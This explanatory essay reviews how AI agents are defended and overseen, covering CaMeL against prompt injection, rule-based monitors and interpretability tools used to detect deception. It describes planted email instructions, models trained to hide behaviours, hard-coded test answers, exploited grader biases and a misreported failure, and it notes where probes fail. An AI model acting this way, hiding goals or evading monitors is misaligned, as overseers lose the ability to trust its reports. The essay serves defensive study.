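CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025 to protect agents from prompt injection. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short Python program. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan.

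If the owner asks the agent to send Anna the file that Ben mentioned in his last email, the plan might look like this:

```
email = last_email(sender="Ben")
name = ask_quarantined("Which file does this mention?", email)
send(to="anna@example.com", attachment=get_file(name))
```

Suppose Ben's email contains an attacker's hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and it can't send anything. The privileged model finished the plan before the interpreter opened the email, so the attacker can't add a step.

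The attacker can still tamper with the data, for example by getting the quarantined model to return "salaries.xlsx" as the file name. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. At the last line of the plan, the interpreter blocks the message because Anna isn't allowed to read the salaries file. If she were allowed, the wrong file would go out, because the labels don't record which file Ben meant.

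These labels make the rule narrower than Schneider's ban on sending after the agent has read any file. The agent can read the salaries file and still write to Anna, as long as the message contains nothing from the file.

Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as email and online banking, and 629 test cases in which text is planted to divert the agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% with no defence, a loss of about one successful task in twelve. That seems a small loss for an agent with access to a bank account.

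*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But better planning won't help with a request like "do whatever Ben's email asks", because CaMeL is designed to keep emails from controlling what the agent does. The paper also applies CaMeL to groups of agents. If planted text reaches one agent in a database record and another through the first agent's reply, both treat it as untrusted data. This limits how far an attack can spread, but agents also treat legitimate requests from each other as data.

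Since a CaMeL plan is a program, people can also analyse it before it runs. Schneider's conditions apply to monitors that watch a single run, and he explicitly excludes theorem provers, which can reason about all possible runs. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "eventually", to verify plans in advance. Such a proof could establish that every run of a plan eventually answers the customer, which no monitor can guarantee, though the answer might still be useless.

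Other researchers want the AI system to prove that each of its answers follows published rules. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), an authority such as a tax office publishes its rules in formal logic. An AI system that calculates someone's tax must supply a proof that the figure follows from the rules and the signed documents, and independent programs check the proof. Before acting on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the answer, the proof and the time in a ledger that nobody can rewrite, so an auditor can later confirm what the user relied on.

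Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax, for whether driverless cars follow rules, and for transparency in recommendations. They exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the published rules. A forged payslip could therefore lead to a wrong tax bill that still has a valid proof.

### A week of research under rules

Rules can take over much more of the oversight in some jobs than in others. For an agent that makes payments, a ban on transfers to unknown accounts may cover most of what its owner worries about. For an agent that does research, rules can cover very little.

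In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on a language model, and extra money for computing. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

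Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures, and rules would have helped with only some of them.

| Failure | What a rule could have done |
|---|---|
| Ignoring instructions about paper length, time for exploration and frequency of reviews | Refused a paper that was too long, too early or short of reviews |
| Poor awareness of resources, with over half the model budget unspent | Reported the unspent money, but not what to spend it on |
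| Poor judgment about what is good enough to publish | Nothing |
| Adding caveats in response to criticism instead of improving the research design | Nothing |
| Staying with unpromising approaches | Set a time limit for each approach, but not chosen a better one |

A monitor could have enforced the instructions in the first row, though an agent could still have complied by sitting idle until the exploration period ended. Catching most of the other failures required someone who could tell good research from bad.

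The experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed, but repeating one of those runs with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) cite these rejections as evidence of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will help overseers least with the work that rules don't cover.

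Tests at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, support part of this. Its staff gave AI models tasks from their own work and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involved judgment.

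In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. People could now write a rule that flags any experiment with many empty answers. But somebody had to notice this mistake first, and the next one will probably be different.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points from one version to the next, so the gap may not be growing everywhere. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

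However, better performance would not make open-ended work easier to check. Even if a future model met every requirement, Epoch's staff would still need to write the requirements and grade the work by hand to confirm this.

### Judgments that rules leave over

Nobody can verify a forecast of an action's real effects in advance, even in principle. Kang and Kim explain that a program can check a mathematical proof because definitions determine what counts as one, whereas whether a forecast is right depends on what happens in the world.

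A forecast can be easy to check after the event. The owner only has to wait to learn whether Anna replied. It is harder to learn whether she replied because of the email, since nobody can observe what she would have done without it. A company could estimate a message's average effect by sending it to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. It can't do the same with a decision it will make only once, or with a disaster.

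How much of what counts as harm can be written as rules depends partly on effort. People can already write rules about transfers over £1,000 or messages to strangers, and they will be able to write many more as they gain experience with agents. But no amount of effort will let a tool confirm that a list of such rules covers everything people mean by harm, because the tool would need a complete formal definition of harm to compare the list with. Suppose the agent emails Ben to say that his project has been cancelled. The email upsets Ben and may lead to him losing his job, but it may still be the right email to send. The same words would be a serious error if nobody had decided to cancel the project.

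Experts can judge whether research is important or well framed, but only with a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because the grading took days and required people who already knew each question deeply. Reviews that take less time and expertise are much less reliable. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again. More money would not remove all of this disagreement, because some reviewers care about different things.

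AI reviewers might bring the cost down, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. But Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An overseer could reasonably use AI reviewers to look for faults, but should be more careful about asking a model whether its own work is good enough.

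Some research also produces a result that a program can measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents were asked to invent a training method as good as a recently published one. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle says that AI "will claim otherwise". An overseer can refute such a claim by running the agent's method and measuring the improvement, even without understanding how the agent came up with it, but the measurement doesn't establish that the improvement was worth pursuing.

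Choices between values can't be verified, even in principle. Suppose the owner has one free hour, and the agent can offer it to a loyal customer with a small problem or a new customer with an urgent one. Two people can agree on every fact about both customers and still disagree about who should get the hour. If the owner decides that urgent problems come first, a monitor can enforce that rule as long as somebody has marked which problems are urgent. Even if such questions have correct answers, as some philosophers think, a proof checker would need moral axioms to start from, and people disagree about those far more than about the axioms of arithmetic.

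## Whether trained interpretability tools can be trusted instruments

A monitor that checks an agent's actions can't detect that "The supplier answered our offer this morning" will mislead Anna. But the agent had read the supplier's refusal before it wrote that sentence, so its network probably held some trace of the refusal at the time. An overseer who could read that trace would have evidence that the agent knew about the refusal, without needing to predict what Anna would conclude.

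At every layer, a language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, uses 768 of them per token at each layer. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but they have no labels, so researchers train tools to interpret them. The main reason to trust a proof checker is that people wrote its rules and can read them, and that reason doesn't apply to a trained tool.

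### Linear probes

A linear probe measures one property that researchers choose in advance, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a text of *n* tokens with activations $x_1$ to $x_n$, a common version averages over the tokens:

$$p = \sigma\left(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j\right)$$

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ turns the score *s* into a probability. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. A one-token text with the activation (1.5, 0.5) would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

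Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the procedure at Google DeepMind. They run texts through the model, record the activations and label each text ℓ = 1 if it has the property and ℓ = 0 if it doesn't. They then choose the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_i \left[\ell_i \ln p_i + (1-\ell_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]$$

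which is large when the probe gives a high probability to the wrong answer. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests a simpler recipe for detecting deception, in which *w* is just the average activation for deceptive texts minus the average for honest ones.

A person can inspect the weights, the labelled texts and every step of the arithmetic, but can't tell from the weights alone which property of the texts they respond to.

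### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many possible ingredients, called features, without anyone choosing them in advance. It rests on the hypothesis that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activations and uses only a few concepts at once. An encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

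$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In the basic version, *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

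The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the strengths, so it penalises explanations that use many features, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could build it from two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or from one, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. If the network stores two separate facts in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder with the lower loss has learned the wrong features.

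In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using 500 million tokens of web text. The training data needs no labels, but the features have to be named afterwards, usually by another language model. Here, GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to guess which of 100 other texts would activate the same feature. A person can read the same texts, but hardly for all 73,728 features.

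### Language models that describe activations

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The training set had about a million questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained, whether a film review was positive, or which words came just before the activation.

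A natural language autoencoder doesn't need known answers. It consists of two language models, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer (AV) writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the activation from the description. Training minimises the error after the round trip:

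$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

Their tools for Claude models preserved 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Both parts started as copies of the model under study, but without further preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both parts on these descriptions. They acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases.

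An overseer can read the descriptions and compare them with the original text, but nobody can inspect how the verbalizer arrived at them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbalizer a black box.

The oversight regress returns when people use a second language model to read the first, because they then need a way to check the second, and often use a third. The Anthropic team had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether claims in the descriptions were true, but it sometimes made mistakes too. The second model is also not independent of the first. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a light fine-tune of the model it monitors, so the two may well share blind spots. Fine-tuning can also create new ones. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that became unable to read particular concepts after further training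 on models that hide a secret word.

Using a copy of the original model as the verbalizer may have advantages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may describe an activation honestly even if the original model would lie about it, because training rewards complete descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues also cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. An overseer who insists on an independent verbalizer may therefore get less accurate descriptions.

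The round trip is a little like a certificate because a program can measure the reconstruction error without trusting the verbalizer. But a small error shows only that the description contains enough information for this particular reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the truth was known. Verbalizers and reconstructors that were trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. The share of statements the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

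The Anthropic team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was probably not in odd word choices. But a paraphrase of a false statement is still false, so these tests can't rule out the kind of code found in the artificial setting. When the team deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

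### Calibration without proof

A thermometer's maker calibrates it by putting it in melting ice and boiling water, marking 0 and 100, and dividing the space between. People trust the readings without a proof that they are correct, because the liquid expands steadily and the test can be repeated.

A linear probe is much like a thermometer. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same activations always give the same reading. It is a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers and plainly has no goals, whereas the Scientist AI proposal needs a long argument to show that its Predictor would have none. Researchers can also calibrate a probe by running it on texts with known answers and counting the errors. Sparse autoencoders share most of these advantages, but the labels on their features do not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that simple linear tools presumably have less capacity than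 a verbalizer to invent information.

The comparison with a thermometer is weaker when people use a tool outside the conditions in which they tested it. A mercury thermometer doesn't work below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, and its owner knows that limit, but nobody knows the corresponding limits of a deception probe. Researchers usually calibrate the probe on lies they told a model to produce, and a capable agent that deceives people for its own reasons may have quite different activations.

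A probe may also measure something that accompanies the property it is meant to detect. If every deceptive training example mentions money and no honest one does, a probe that detects talk of money will get a perfect score. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes deliberately trained on such accompanying features, and found that the ordinary ones often achieved high accuracy while relying heavily on the same features.

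Even a correctly labelled probe gives readings without certificates to show which ones are right. Suppose a probe flags 95% of misleading emails and 1% of honest ones, and one email in 1,000 is misleading. Among 10,000 emails, it will flag nine or ten of the ten misleading ones and about 100 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten will be right.

### How probes perform outside their training data

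*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), reports that deception probes failed even in straightforward cases and flagged responses that weren't deceptive. Such probes are commonly scored by AUC, the chance that a random deceptive response gets a higher reading than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best single probe improved this score by 0.032. Matching a different probe to each type of deception could have improved it by 0.108, but the researchers calculated that figure after seeing which probe worked best on each type. They also found that the wording of the pair of instructions used to create the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. It is worrying for an instrument's performance to depend so much on how its training examples were created.

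Some probes have labels that their training doesn't justify. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, and notes that some "deception" probes had effectively learned to detect false statements. A model that plays a flat-earther makes false statements, but it doesn't deceive the person who asked for the performance. The sentence about the supplier deceives Anna even though it isn't false.

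Probes for harmful requests have a better record, and Google uses them in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A combined system, in which the probe classified the clear cases and a language model classified the uncertain 8%, made fewer errors than either method alone.

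The main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose a probe averages its token scores and flags any prompt whose average is above 0, and that 20 harmful tokens each score 5 while all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is about −0.99, so the probe misses the same harmful passage. Some of the new designs replace the average with the highest score, which is 5 in both cases. The new designs handled long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

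More accurate probes can also lose some of the simplicity that made probes attractive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a small recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next. The network's training data includes records of attacks invented by an automated attacker. The overseer then has to trust both a second neural network and data from another automated system.

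### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time, to test whether sparse autoencoders recover the features a network really uses. In the more realistic of two versions, where some directions appeared far more often than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while the fourth recovered 43%. The directions those three recovered were almost all common ones, and an overseer worried about rare and dangerous plans most needs the uncommon ones.

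Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the paper compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation it explains | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when a feature activates | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
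| Changing one fact (Paris is in Japan) but not others (Parisians speak French) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The most successful kind of baseline was only partly random, since training could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees. Versions with completely fixed parts explained only about 60% of the variation, so training does accomplish something. But an autoencoder can pass all four tests with features that training has barely shaped, so passing them is weak evidence that its features are the network's own. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of the tools.

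Instruments of the same make should agree, and sparse autoencoders trained the same way often end up with different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that more data improves agreement. It compared autoencoders trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

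The disagreement may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the useful signal. The others individually have little effect and mostly divide up the same small regions of the space in different ways. An overseer could therefore train several autoencoders and rely only on the features they share.

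Readings can also change when somebody rewords a sentence. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give the example of a request about cultivating a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, the strongest features described workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through. Replacing one word with a badly chosen synonym left roughly 11 of the 20 strongest features in place in GPT-2 and about 17 in Gemma 2 2B. Part of this change comes from the language model itself, since 21% of the one-word changes also altered its prediction of the next word.

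If overseers know what they want to detect and have labelled examples, a plain probe is the simpler choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared plain probes with probes built on autoencoder features, and Korznikov and colleagues list it among the studies in which autoencoders generalised poorly. Korznikov and colleagues also suggest that with tens of thousands of features, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

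### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by training a model to keep a secret and checking whether the tool finds it. Karvonen and colleagues used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Their activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is a real advance, but the oracle is still a poor instrument because it answers just as readily when it is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence had little to do with whether its answer was correct.

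The largest test so far is *AuditBench*, in which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or hard-coding the answers to software tests, and was further trained not to confess to it. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

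The agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% by having another model write varied openings for the target model to continue, which required no access to activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models. On the models trained most strongly against confession, the agent's success rate was three or four percentage points lower with these tools than with no extra tool.

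Sparse autoencoders did help with some secrets. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 runs to 8 with an autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, though two tools that only used prompts reached 15. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to use it. One autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent never guessed that the model was hard-coding test answers. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have done better, so the results partly reflect that model's ability.

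Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly tried to please the program that had graded it in training. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of such graders, including a fondness for chocolate in recipes. Agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder could work out that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't help. But the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer had started as a copy of the secretive model, so its weights already contained traces of the Oxford study. A verbalizer trained on a later layer never mentioned the graders' biases as such, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the main finding.

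Planted secrets are imperfect test cases, because Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a goal that developed gradually. Tests on ordinary models give mixed results too. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The Anthropic team applied their tool to 50 random tokens of each response and detected this suspicion less often than the model had stated it. Even tokens right next to the statement produced descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion.

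More training doesn't reliably fix such problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the tools for Qwen3-8B on several kinds of audit task. Every score improved early in training, but two later declined even as reconstruction continued to improve, so reconstruction, which training optimises, is an unreliable guide to usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones, which adds another AI judge to the oversight chain.

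Anthropic uses these tools in audits before it releases a model, and one of its cases suggests that they can sensibly be used to produce leads for people to check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tools' descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker, so the team looked for and found training examples that paired translated English questions with untranslated foreign-language answers. The team could read the training data directly, so it didn't have to trust the descriptions.

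### Proofs that use an explanation

Some researchers want to test an explanation of a network by using it in a proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for tiny one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers.

If a network has to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running it on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. A good explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. For example, if it works by paying most attention to the largest number, part of the proof can compare the numbers in pairs, and there are only 2,016 pairs.

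*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier program *V* that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation *E*, and returns a guaranteed minimum:

$$\text{accuracy} \ge V(\theta, E)$$

A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false, so people can accept explanations from an untrusted AI system, just as they can accept proofs from one.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine symmetries, such as rearrangements of five objects. It found that a better explanation of these networks gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs. But researchers had to write each proof by hand, and the networks did only one small task.

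In 2026, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) showed how to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. The test model had 33 million parameters and could write simple children's stories. The method gave meaningful guarantees for some single layers but not for the whole model, because errors can grow from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error at layer *l*, and the layer can multiply an earlier error by up to $K_l$, then

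$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l$$

If each layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. The real error may be much smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues had found a similar problem in their one-layer networks, where small, patternless errors added up.

Ladner and Althoff reached larger models by proving less. They adapted neural network verifiers to bound how far an autoencoder's output can differ from the activation it copies when someone replaces words with synonyms. They did this one layer at a time, in models from GPT-2 up to Gemma 2 2B. Training an autoencoder to suit the verifier cut the guaranteed maximum error by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every synonym substitution.

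Such a proof can show that the autoencoder closely reproduces a layer's activations, but not that its features are labelled correctly, for example that a feature labelled "pathogen" is about pathogens.

### Conditions for a trusted instrument

A trained tool can count as an instrument if people can rely on its readings, within a known error rate, without needing another AI system to vouch for them. That requires four conditions:

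1. **Simplicity.** People can repeat the calculation and inspect everything that training adjusted.
2. **Independence.** The tool is not a copy of the model it reads, and that model did not supply its labels.
3. **Known right answers.** Researchers have measured the tool's errors on cases like those it will meet, where they knew the truth by other means.
4. **No training against it.** Readings can degrade when developers optimise a model against them, so nobody may have done so.

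The last condition depends on what developers do to the model, and a tool can't guarantee it. The tools differ on the other three.

| Tool | Simplicity | Independence | Known right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for harmful requests | Yes | Yes, if people write or check the labels | Yes, for the kinds of request that people have labelled |
| Linear probe for deception | Yes | Yes, on the same terms | Mostly for staged deception |
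| Sparse autoencoder | The arithmetic is simple, but there are too many features to inspect | The arithmetic is separate, but a language model usually names the features | Only for artificial activations and a few planted secrets |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | No | No, it usually starts as a copy | For planted secrets and facts about the text |

A linear probe for harmful requests comes closest to meeting all four. People can tell whether a request asks for an attack by reading it, so they can measure the probe's errors and measure them again when users start to write differently. The probe still makes errors that a sound proof checker would not, and attackers can search for those errors.

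A deception probe is just as simple, but nobody has a collection of real deceptions by capable agents to calibrate it on. Until somebody does, a high reading is a reason to investigate the agent, but its emails still need checking when the reading is low.

Sparse autoencoders and describing models don't meet the conditions, but they can still help an overseer who treats their output as a lead to check. A description that points to a faulty batch of training data is useful even if the describing model is often wrong, because a person can inspect the data.
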